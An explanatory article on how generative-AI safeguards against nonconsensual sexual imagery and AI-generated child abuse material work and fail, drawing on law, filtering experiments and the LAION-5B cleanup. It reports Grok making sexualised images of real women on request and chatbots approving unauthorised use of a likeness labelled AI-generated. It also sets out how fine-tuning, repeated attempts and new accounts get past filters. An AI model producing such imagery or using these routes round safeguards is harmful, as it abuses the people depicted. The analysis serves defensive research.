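# Safety training, red-teaming and moderation classifiers against nonconsensual sexual imagery

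## What nonconsensual sexual imagery is and where defences act

Nonconsensual sexual imagery means sexual or sexualised images or video of an identifiable real person, made or shared without that person's consent. The older kind consists of real intimate photographs, often posted by a former partner. Image and video generators can now produce such imagery from an ordinary portrait or, for a famous person, sometimes from just a name. Most of the people depicted are women and girls.

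Researchers often call nonconsensual sexual imagery "nonconsensual intimate imagery", or NCII, while the press tends to call it "deepfake pornography". Activists have objected to the press's term because "pornography" implies consent, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind the abuse.

AI-generated nonconsensual sexual imagery dates from about 2017. That December, users of the forum site Reddit made dozens of nude pictures of women celebrities with a face-swapping model, which pastes one person's face onto another's body. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who shared such videos. Face-swapping remained the main method until about 2022, and the early tools required technical skill and often gave poor results. Stable Diffusion then appeared. Anyone could download this image generator's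 parameters, and people adapted it and its successors into tens of thousands of variants for making this imagery. By March 2025, chatbots could edit photos, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described an image generator inside ChatGPT that could transform a user's picture. The magazine WIRED found people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis, and in December 2025 users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

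Nonconsensual sexual imagery harms its subject even when viewers know it is fake. In *Position*, a paper on the priorities of deepfake research, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) separate harm to the viewer, who may believe something false, from harm to the subject, whose likeness someone has used against her will. A label reading "made with AI" addresses only the harm to the viewer, and prominent forums for this material already label it as fake. Of the 39 highly cited papers on technical defences against deepfakes that they reviewed, 34 never mentioned sexual imagery, five mentioned it in passing, and none offered a method designed for it. The review shows how far the best-known deepfake research has concentrated on telling real from fake. It provides little evidence about work on making generators themselves safer, because the sample came from searches for words like "detection" and "watermark".

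### What counts as sexual, and what the law adds for children

Nudity is a poor test of whether a picture counts as nonconsensual sexual imagery. Qiwei and colleagues include pictures in which the subject is not fully nude, and they cite recent attempts to remove women's hijabs. Legislators have defined such imagery differently.

In England and Wales, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* counts a person as being in an "intimate state" if the image shows a sexual act or exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, including when only underwear or see-through clothing covers them. The definition excludes anything of a kind ordinarily seen in public, except breastfeeding. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* applies this definition to fakes. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else for one, even if no image results.

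American federal law is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* covers only images that show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or else sexual fluids or explicit conduct. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) uses the same definition for "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic pictures. The Act makes it a crime to publish a forgery or threaten to, but not to make one and keep it. The United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia have criminalised creation itself, as Harlan, Jo and Crockett note in *Mapping the Burden*, a study of how platforms handle reports from victims.

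The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to the AI systems as well as the people who use them. It bans realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or explicit activity without their consent, but expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate part. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law.

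Altering a photograph of a clothed woman to show her in underwear that covers every intimate part is probably an offence in England and Wales, but the American and European definitions don't cover it. If the altered image shows her in a bikini instead, it is unclear whether even the law in England and Wales covers it, because people ordinarily wear bikinis in public. An image edited to remove a woman's hijab falls outside all three definitions. A filter built to detect nudity, or to match the narrowest of these laws, will miss images that the women in them would call abuse.

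Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, regardless of consent. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* on the sexual exploitation of children covers computer-generated pictures that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, and pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in it. The FBI has warned the public that federal law forbids producing, distributing, receiving or possessing CSAM, "including realistic computer-generated images".

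The legal and everyday meanings of CSAM do not fully match. American law requires "sexually explicit conduct", which includes a lascivious display of the genitals but not every nude picture of a child. Some intimate images of minors therefore fell outside the CSAM statute until the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish them with intent to abuse, humiliate or arouse, as Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* explains. Britain outlaws even cartoon-style material, while some EU member states do not outlaw AI-generated CSAM at all, according to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a data report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such material and works to have it taken down.

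### From noise to a picture

Most of the image generators that people have misused since 2022 are diffusion models, which are trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures. The training program adds random noise, like television static, to a picture and has a neural network predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program compares the prediction with the actual noise, adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this with other pictures and amounts of noise. Over many repetitions, the network learns what pictures tend to look like when their captions mention a red bicycle, a beach or a particular actor.

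The noisy picture is *a* × picture + *b* × noise, where *a* shrinks and *b* grows as the noise level rises. Training minimises the squared difference between the true noise and the noise the network predicts from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network guesses the noise, using the user's prompt in place of the caption, and the program subtracts part of that guess. After some tens of these rounds, the result is a picture that fits the prompt. Many systems make two guesses in every round, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the picture and expands it to full size at the end.

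The ability to draw a nude body is spread across the program's parameters, so there is no stored photograph that a developer could delete to remove it. Different starting noise also gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce a harmless image on one attempt and a forbidden one on the next. Some newer generators inside chatbots instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, but developers can place defences at the same points.

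### Three routes to a real person

An AI-generated nonconsensual sexual image combines a real person's likeness with sexual content. The generator usually supplies the sexual content, and the likeness can come from three sources.

Typing a person's **name** reproduces their face if the training data held many captioned photographs of them, because the network has learned to associate the two. This works for celebrities and politicians, but not for a private person whose pictures were missing from the data or had no name attached.

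Many generators accept an uploaded picture along with the text and redraw all or part of it. Nudification uses this feature to edit a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. The model keeps the face and generates a body. The result reveals nothing about the person's actual body, though a viewer may be unable to tell. The edit takes minutes and needs only one picture, and anybody can be the target. The FBI has described teenagers doing this to ordinary clothed pictures of their classmates.

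Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. With a handful of reference photographs, a user can train a model to reproduce a face that wasn't in its original training data, then generate that person in new scenes without uploading anything again. One common technique leaves the original parameters unchanged and stores the adjustments in a small add-on file, which people can share. Qiwei and colleagues describe such techniques as standard tools in the communities that make this imagery. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters or to a service that offers it.

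A defence against one route may not work against another. Blocking a list of celebrity names does not protect a private person, such as a classmate, and removing every actor from the training data does not stop users from uploading a photo of someone for the model to alter.

### One request through a closed service

Users can reach a closed-weight model only through its operator's service, so the operator can check what goes in and what comes out. For example, a user might upload a colleague's holiday photograph and ask for a nude version.

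The first defence is training-data filtering, in which the developer removes chosen kinds of images before training the model. A model that has seen few sexual images has less to draw on when generating one. Ding and colleagues report that an undressing program from 2019 could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on images of women. They also report that researchers have found pornography and known CSAM in large general-purpose collections of web images.

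The next defence is the model's own behaviour. In a chatbot, a language model usually reads the request first and decides whether to pass it to the image generator. Safety training, which follows the main training run, can make the language model refuse or avoid unwanted content. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 places refusals at this stage, before the image model has drawn anything. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) The developer can also use concept removal, which changes the image generator's parameters so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content.

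If the language model lets the request through, a prompt filter can still stop it. The filter is a classifier, separate from the generator, that checks the user's text and any uploaded picture before generation starts. It might flag sexual wording, a famous name, or a real person's photograph combined with an instruction to undress them.

If the filter also misses the request, perhaps because the wording was innocuous, the generator makes the picture and an output classifier examines it before the user sees it. OpenAI's card describes a final check at this stage, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) builds on the same foundations with added safeguards. Unlike every earlier check, an output classifier can examine the picture itself, however the user phrased the request, but it cannot tell from the picture whether the colleague agreed.

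Finally, the operator can link repeated attempts to one account, then warn, suspend or report the user. Account enforcement does little to prevent a user's first image but is much more effective against repeated abuse.

The European regulation gives similar examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filtering and abuse detection.

### When the user has the weights

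An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run privately and alter. When the same request runs on the user's own computer, most of the sequence above is absent.

| Defence | Where it sits | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | In the parameters | Survives, but fine-tuning can supply what the filter removed |
| Safety training and concept removal | In the parameters | Survives at first; the user can train the model further and weaken it |
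| Prompt filter | Separate software | Optional: the user can run the model without it |
| Output classifier | Separate software | Optional, for the same reason |
| Account enforcement | The operator's records | Gone: the user has no account and the developer sees no requests |

A developer can ship a classifier with the model's weights. It may well stop people who come across forbidden content by accident or never change the default settings, but it can't stop someone who is determined to remove it. A chatbot's refusals also don't apply to an image generator that someone downloads separately, because the two are different models.

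The remaining defence is whatever the developer built into the parameters, and how long it lasts depends on how much data, money and skill it takes to train it away. The nearest substitute for account enforcement is the website that hosts model files, which can take down a variant made to imitate a real person. Qiwei and colleagues report that when the model-sharing site Civitai banned such variants, the variants moved to another host, Hugging Face.

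All five defences are meant to stop a generator from producing the picture. Hash matching, by contrast, finds copies of a picture already identified, and watermarking marks a picture as AI-made but does not prevent it. People can also alter their own photographs to disrupt models used to learn from or edit them. This acts before a picture is generated, but it leaves the work to the possible victim and does not protect photographs already online.

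## What follows from definitions and arithmetic alone

Before anyone tests a generator, the meaning of consent and some simple probability already limit what its defences can do.

### Why a picture cannot show consent

Three premises explain why an output classifier cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed:

1. Whether a sexual image of an identifiable adult is nonconsensual sexual imagery depends on whether that adult consented to it.
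2. Two identical images can differ in consent.
3. A classifier that receives only the image has to treat identical images alike.

A classifier that sees only an image and the inputs used to make it cannot detect whether the person depicted consented. Suppose a woman makes a nude picture of herself from a holiday photograph, and her former partner later makes the same picture without her consent, using the same model, photograph, prompt and starting noise. The two files are identical, so the classifier must either wrongly block her picture along with his or wrongly pass his along with hers.

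Even if such twins are rare and a classifier can learn how consensual pictures usually differ from the others, its accuracy has a limit. If a share *q* of the pictures that look a certain way lack consent, the classifier makes the fewest errors by blocking them all when *q* is above one half and passing them all when it is below. It will still be wrong about a share equal to the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, and neither more training data nor a larger network can reduce that. When *q* is close to 1, blocking all of these pictures is nearly always right. Image filters can therefore be useful, but their accuracy depends on who is using the service.

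*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) provides some evidence about *q*. It examined 1,526 public conversations on X in which a user asked Grok to sexualise a picture of a real person and Grok did so. An annotator read each conversation for signs of consent. In 57 the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 they referred to someone else. If that wording were a reliable guide, *q* would be 96%, and blocking every request would have wrongly refused 57. The researchers call it "only a proxy" because they could not check who was asking or what the other person had agreed to. On a site for adult performers, *q* would presumably be much lower.

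The argument does not apply to CSAM, because material is CSAM regardless of consent. A classifier for CSAM can therefore target the content itself, though it still has to estimate age from appearance.

Telling real pictures from fakes doesn't help either. In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Qiwei and colleagues treat whether a picture is fake as independent of whether its subject consented. A perfect detector of fakes would flag a woman's AI-made nude self-portrait and clear the real photographs that her former partner leaked. None of the 39 deepfake-defence papers they surveyed built a defence against this harm.

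### What filters look for instead

An image does not show whether the person in it consented, so filters look for features that tend to accompany a lack of consent. Relying on any of these features means flagging some consensual images and missing some nonconsensual ones.

| Stand-in | Wrongly permits | Wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | A colleague edited into a bikini; a woman whose hijab the model removed | Medical pictures, art, nudes of invented people, consenting adults |
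| A real face | Someone recognisable by a tattoo | Political satire; a user's own new profile picture |
| An edited upload | A celebrity generated from a name; a classmate generated by a fine-tuned model | Retouched wedding photographs; trying on clothes virtually |

If an operator blocks only when all three are present, the wedding photographs and the medical pictures get through, but so does everything that any one of the three misses. Blocking when any one is present catches more, but it also blocks those harmless pictures and would make the service useless for most photo editing.

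How readily to block content depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Qiwei and colleagues argue that the harms are unequal, because an operator can often undo a temporary restriction on consensual content, while the harm from sexual abuse is irreversible. But Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, says in the podcast *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026) that when companies respond to regulation with very broad prohibitions, the activity sometimes moves to the parts of the internet where it is hardest to control. Both points are compatible with blocking sexual pictures of real people by default while allowing nudes of invented people, but neither supports a general ban on nudity.

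Even that narrower rule needs a test for "real people". Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that existing legal guidance does not specify how closely a generated picture must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable, or which features count. This can decide the case for a picture generated from text, but it rarely matters for an edited photograph, because the real face is still there.

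### Consent from outside the picture

The conclusion above applies only to classifiers that receive nothing but the image. An operator can also ask for consent separately, and some have.

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes two ways of handling consent in Sora, a video app that the company closed in April 2026. In the first, users recorded their own likeness as a "character", chose who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video that included their character, even other people's drafts. In the second, users who uploaded a photograph of other people had to declare that those people had consented, so the assurance of consent came from the uploader and not from the people in the photograph.

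Other systems use the first kind. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on talking avatars from the video company HeyGen, reports that the person represented must verify each custom avatar and can later ask for its removal. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues argue for conditional permission, so that agreeing to one use does not mean agreeing to all.

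AI systems can follow such conditions when someone spells them out. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) gave five chatbots a picture of the researcher's own face, a request to use it in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement, and a written licence record. Some requests came with an explicit rule that any use needs valid permission. Under that rule, the chatbots approved all 60 authorised requests in the main test. Across every version of the experiment, they approved none of the 540 requests in which permission was missing, refused, withdrawn, limited to another purpose or merely claimed by the requester. Without the rule, they wrote the advertising material in 12 of 75 unauthorised cases. In five of those cases, the only evidence of permission was a note that the woman had agreed verbally.

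The study used one person's face and no sexual content, and the chatbots made decisions or wrote briefs instead of generating pictures. Ren also supplied each record as text. The results therefore concern whether a system obeys a record, and don't address the harder problem of whether the record is true.

An adult performer who wants generated sexual images of herself is the easiest case. She can prove who she is and state what she permits, and the operator can check each request against that. Sora never offered this, because OpenAI blocked sexual material even when the subject had consented. Such a policy protects people from forged consent, but it also excludes the performer. Where an operator does accept her consent, its scope matters, because agreeing to pose for a photograph is not agreeing to have it altered. Redmiles told DiResta and colleagues that some commercial performers regard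 the reuse or editing of their material as theft, and others as both theft and a sexual harm.

The second case is a private person whom somebody sexualises in a picture without undressing her. In January 2026 eight US senators wrote to six technology companies about such "bikini" and "non-nude" pictures, according to National Law Review's *What is a Bikini or Non-nude Deepfake?* (2026). She has no record of permission on file, so a rule that blocks pictures without one would protect her, but only if the system recognises that the picture needs permission. The system would have to judge that from a proxy, and a nudity filter would miss her. The operator could instead require permission for every edit of every real person, but then nobody could brighten a group photograph without asking everyone in it. Having users declare that they have permission is weaker still, because the user is the one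 with a reason to lie. A declaration might make some users hesitate, and it leaves a false statement for investigators to find.

In the third case, an accidental lookalike, a user describes an invented person and the generator returns a real person's face. Redmiles notes that this can happen when a model's training included many pictures of one celebrity. The user named nobody and uploaded nothing, so the operator has no one to look up. The operator could compare every generated face with a register of people who have refused, but researchers have barely tested face matching on generated pictures, and most people would never join the register.

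Ren found a related error when one of the test pictures was an AI-generated likeness of the researcher. With no licence in place, the chatbots approved 5 of 15 requests to use the picture when a record described it as AI-generated, compared with none of 14 without that record. They approved 8 of 15 when the record also named the requester as the file's copyright holder. In all 13 approvals, the chatbots' stated reason was that an AI-generated picture showed no real person. They never made this error when an explicit refusal was on file, but someone who doesn't know the picture exists is unlikely to have filed one.

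### Joining concepts learned apart

Training-data filtering has a different weakness. A generator can make a nude picture of a classmate even if its training data included no nude pictures of her, because it can combine her face from an uploaded photo with what it learned about nude bodies from other pictures.

CSAM has the same structure. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) splits the American definition into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned the first from ordinary pictures of children and the second from adult sexual pictures may be able to combine them without having seen any CSAM. The developer may therefore have to remove one of the two components from the training data as well as the CSAM itself.

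Withholding either people or sexual content from the training data has drawbacks. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier team that removed every picture of a person and then could not get the model to draw people at all. Few customers would want that model. Creţu and colleagues studied removing children because "under 18" is easier to define than sexual conduct. For nonconsensual imagery of adults, removing faces achieves little when the user can upload one, so sexual content is the component that a developer can realistically withhold.

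How well a model combines concepts has to be tested by experiment. Mai and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a model gains this ability once it has learned each concept reliably. They also cite benchmarks in which quality falls as the number of concepts in a picture grows. A model that has learned one of the concepts poorly may produce poor combinations.

The components can also be in separate pieces of software. A general photo-editing model and a small add-on file trained on one woman's face may be harmless separately and produce abusive pictures together. Similarly, Fontana and colleagues describe requests on X in which the harm came from the relationship between the text and the attached pictures. In either case, a filter that checks each part alone can pass all of them.

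### How many attempts a defence can withstand

If a defence cannot rule out a forbidden picture, the next question is how long an attacker needs to get one. Creţu and colleagues borrow an idea from cryptography and define a game. The attacker first alters the model, if the service allows it, then chooses a prompt and starting noise, generates a picture and checks whether it shows the wanted content. If it does, the attacker wins.

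The game assumes an attacker who doesn't have consent, so consent causes no difficulty here. The game measures only security. A model that refuses every request would be perfectly secure but useless, so a developer has to count wrongly refused requests separately.

Let *r* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of success, the attacker needs the smallest *n* for which (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The times below assume 30 seconds per attempt.

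| Success per attempt (*r*) | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 7 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |

A patient attacker can beat a defence in an evening even if it stops 99 of every 100 attempts. In the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, which used a harmless proxy concept, at most 12 attempts were enough against a model trained on filtered data.

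They propose calling a model secure against a given attacker if the total time needed to alter it and make all the attempts exceeds some long period, such as 20 years. At 30 seconds per attempt, a closed service would need an *r* of about one in seven million. For an open-weight model, the time needed to alter it matters more. Fine-tuning typically takes less than an hour, and a good defence would have to make it take about as long as training a new model from scratch.

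The same formula applies to people who test defences. If *r* is 1%, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. The tester would need 299 failures in a row to rule out an *r* of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

**Account bans** limit *n*. If the operator closes an account after five attempts, an attacker with an *r* of 1% has a 5% chance of succeeding, and one with an *r* of 20% has a 67% chance. More realistically, the operator bans a user the first time it catches an attempt. If it catches each attempt with probability *d*, the chance of succeeding before the ban is *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is one in ten when *r* is 1% and *d* is 9%. Creţu and colleagues warn that attackers can open more accounts, and 29 accounts would bring the chance back to 95%.

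The 1,526 pictures that Fontana and colleagues confirmed on X came from 839 users. Banning each user after the first picture would have prevented at most 687 of them, or 45%. The true share could be higher, because the researchers collected only a sample of conversations, and some users who appear once in it may have made other pictures.

**Dependence between attempts** can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose *r* averages 1% because one photograph in 20 gets past the filter 20% of the time and the other 19 never do. An attacker with only one photograph of the victim then has at most a 5% chance of success, even after thousands of attempts. The formula for independent attempts would give 95% after 299. Similarly, if a prompt filter always gives the same answer to identical text, sending that text repeatedly counts as one attempt.

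Attackers also learn from failure. If *r* starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, 23 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers in communities that share working methods can start at the higher rate others have already reached.

How much protection several filters add depends on whether they miss the same requests. If three filters each stop 90% of forbidden requests and fail independently, one request in 1,000 gets through, and an attacker needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If all three miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, and 29 attempts are enough. Adding a filter that resembles the existing ones may therefore stop very few additional requests.

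Whether a given number of attempts is enough of an obstacle depends on the attacker. Qiwei and colleagues answer the objection that prevention is technically hopeless by arguing that defences should aim for friction. Teenagers and former partners account for much of the harassment, and many of them lack the skill to get past even an imperfect defence. A classmate acting on impulse may well give up long before the 299th attempt. Creţu and colleagues expect much more persistence from people seeking CSAM, who already break the law, may share costs, and might consider days of generating pictures safer than obtaining real material.

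## Experiments on filtering training data

Developers who filter training data hope to lower *r*, the chance that one attempt produces a forbidden picture. To measure the effect, researchers train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare their outputs.

### Three things a developer could remove

Because a model can combine children and sexual content that it learned from separate pictures, a developer has to remove more than CSAM itself.

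Removing all images of people from the training data would protect both adults and children, but the model could no longer draw people. Removing only images of children would limit the model less but would not protect adults. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing images of children from datasets that also include adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues report that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations. Of the three options, only removing sexual images protects adults and leaves the model able to draw people. It requires a workable definition of sexual content and would probably also remove some art and medical pictures.

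*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on faster image generators, notes that developers usually don't disclose details of their training data. For their own training run, the researchers kept only images that an automatic classifier scored below 0.2 for sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and more than 90% of their dataset passed.

### CSAM in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is one of the few training datasets that outsiders could inspect. LAION (2023), the nonprofit that compiled it, described its datasets as containing more than 5.85 billion links to pictures on the public web, but not the pictures themselves. Developers trained the early Stable Diffusion models on parts of LAION-5B.

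David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for CSAM and published the results in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel mainly used hash matching, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, but also looked for pictures that resembled the matches and ran classifiers. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. Some of the material had come from mainstream social media.

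The search led to 1,008 validated links, about one in 5.8 million. LAION's own filters had missed them before release. LAION withdrew the dataset and spent eight months cleaning it.

LAION (2024), in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, reported checking the dataset against 16.2 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre, along with Thiel's own list, and removing 2,236 links, including the original 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. The bound covers only material the child-protection groups already knew about. An unreported picture has no fingerprint on any list, and the type of fingerprint LAION used changes completely when someone resizes or recompresses a file. LAION concluded that existing filters alone are not reliable enough to guarantee a dataset free of CSAM, and it urged others to use the lists as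 well.

LAION released two cleaned versions of its dataset. One leaves out about 65 million pictures that had suspicious keywords and that a classifier rated almost certainly unsafe. The other uses a much lower classifier threshold to remove most sexual images, and leaves out 176 million pictures, or 3% of the original.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but called for withdrawing the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway ML took down one old version of Stable Diffusion that week, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

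Amazon has since searched its own training data and found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025, which it removed before training, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). How many were really CSAM is unknown. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company deliberately set a broad matching threshold, "which yields a high percentage of false positives". This is sensible for filtering training data, because removing a harmless picture barely affects the model, but much less sensible for reporting. Amazon sent every match to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, without the file or its fingerprint. For the next six months, the public believed that Amazon's 380,000 reports from the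 first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated images, but none of them did.

### Finding the pictures of children

No list of fingerprints exists for ordinary pictures of children, so a developer who wants to remove them needs software that can recognise a child. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on two samples of web pictures with hand-made labels. Some methods estimated ages from faces, some asked an AI model whether the picture showed a child, and others looked only at the caption. These were the best results on the larger sample, which consisted of about 10,000 pictures of people:

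| What the method examined | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The third method found the most pictures of children, partly because it flagged so many pictures overall. It included a keyword search that matched fragments of words, so "brat" flagged any caption containing "celebration". Only about a third of the pictures the method flagged showed a child.

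On the second sample, the best method caught 92.4%, but running it on the full dataset would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. Creţu and colleagues instead used one that caught 87.3%.

Suppose a dataset has a billion pictures and 7% of them show children, as in the collection behind the larger sample. A filter that misses 6% of those 70 million pictures leaves 4.2 million in the dataset. In the experiment, the method that caught 93.9% of the pictures of children deleted 27.2% of its whole dataset. At the same rates, it would delete 272 million of the billion pictures, of which only about 66 million would show children.

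A model can learn a concept from far fewer than 4.2 million examples. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How Many Images Does It Take?* that image generators begin to imitate a particular face or art style after seeing 200 to 600 pictures of it. To leave only 600 of the 70 million images, a filter would have to catch more than 99.999% of them. The comparison is loose, because "child" covers far more variety than one face or style, but no detector in the test came close to that rate.

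### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on two datasets, one of 2.3 million general web pictures and one of 34.3 million pictures with faces. For each dataset, they trained one model on the full set and another on the filtered set. The two models in each pair had the same design, starting parameters and training order, so any systematic difference in their pictures should come from the filtering. The filtered datasets still contained an estimated 9,800 and 519,000 pictures of children, respectively.

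Creţu and colleagues could not test whether the models produced CSAM, since making it would be illegal and unethical. They used a harmless proxy instead, a child wearing glasses. The glasses stand in for sexual content, which this kind of filter leaves in the data. The researchers chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers perceive a child.

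The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the pictures, telling them only that this was an image-labelling study. About five people rated each picture on a seven-point scale, from very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses to very confident that it did. A rating of "slightly confident" that it did, or higher, counted as a success.

| | General web pictures | Pictures with faces |
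|---|---|---|
| Attempts for a 95% chance, filtered model, hand-written prompts | 12 | 9 |
| The same, with automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model, hand-written prompts | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering made raters much less confident that the models' pictures showed a child with glasses. But needing 12 attempts implies that *r* was still between 22% and 24%, far above the one in seven million that a closed service would need to withstand attempts for 20 years.

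In the figure of 12, a picture of an apparent 15-year-old counts as a success, and filtering had shifted the pictures from young children towards teenagers. The figure would be higher if only pictures of young children counted, though Creţu and colleagues did not calculate it. Sexual imagery of a 15-year-old is still CSAM, so a developer could not claim that the shift in age solves the problem.

Fine-tuning removed most of the protection. After a short run on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered model for general web pictures took one more attempt than the unfiltered version, and the filtered model for faces took no more. The children still looked about three years older after the researchers adjusted for differences in style and quality.

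Creţu and colleagues also fine-tuned models to reproduce the faces of three child actors who had become famous after the training data was collected. Raters' judgments showed no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, either in showing a child with glasses or in resembling the actor. The test used only 120 pictures and five raters from within the team, so it could have missed a modest difference. The result is still a bad sign for people with no public profile, because fine-tuning supplies what the training data lacked.

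### When the filter misses nothing

Better detectors might solve the problem of pictures that remain after filtering. To see what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that was certainly absent from a model's training data. They chose a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the release of the Stable Diffusion version they used.

In at least 100 attempts, prompting alone never produced the character. If those attempts were independent, they rule out a success rate *r* above about 3%. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The character's name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled. The model then succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts, but only after they had also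 fine-tuned the part of it that processes the prompt.

This is mildly encouraging for a closed-weight model whose operator offers no fine-tuning, because prompts alone might fail if the detector missed nothing. It is discouraging for an open-weight model, since a better detector would not have helped. A cartoon character is also easier to leave out of training data than childhood. A model trained without images of children would still have been trained on images of adults, dolls and school uniforms, and might get close by combining them.

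### Damage to harmless pictures

Filtering images of children out of the training data also removes much of what appears alongside them. Creţu and colleagues prompted the filtered and unfiltered models for 50 pictures each of a playground, a mother and a woman.

For the models trained on pictures with faces, filtering lowered raters' confidence that they were looking at a playground by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. Every picture in that dataset contained a face, and the faces at playgrounds are mostly children's, so the filter had probably deleted most of the playgrounds. The general web dataset included many pictures without people, and the same kind of filter did not significantly change raters' confidence about playgrounds there. Filtering made mothers look older, by about 12 years with the general dataset and 9 with the face dataset. The filtered face model also drew more women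 and mothers as paintings or other stylised images.

A filter with fewer false positives corrected the age of the mothers in the face model, but it made playgrounds harder to generate in the general image model. The broader filter had not affected playgrounds in that model.

A standard automatic measure of image quality, which compares a large batch of generated pictures with real ones, detected almost none of this. It changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, so a developer who checked only that score could easily conclude that filtering had no drawbacks.

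### From glasses to abuse

The experiment is good evidence about small models' pictures of children wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues say they cannot confirm that the findings extend to CSAM, because testing this would be a crime.

The proxy may make filtering look worse than it is. CSAM is more complex than a face with glasses. The pictures in the study all centred on faces, and any bodies in them were clothed, so the raters never judged whether a filtered model could draw a child's body. The model may also have had less need to combine separate concepts than it seems. The thousands of pictures that the filter missed presumably included some children wearing glasses, and the model could have learned the whole concept from those. A dataset cleaned of known CSAM would contain far fewer such examples.

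The experiment may overstate how well filtering works. The models were small, trained for about five days on four processors, and a current commercial model is much better at combining things it learned separately. Creţu and colleagues also argue that a filter with the same detection rate would miss more pictures of children in a larger dataset, which should make it less effective. They therefore treat their result on the smaller dataset as an upper limit on the difficulty of getting around the filter.

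These considerations don't simply cancel out, and nobody has measured how much each one matters, so the exact figure of 12 attempts shouldn't be assumed to apply to real abuse material. The finding about fine-tuning is more likely to generalize, since it held for two datasets and for an unrelated cartoon character.

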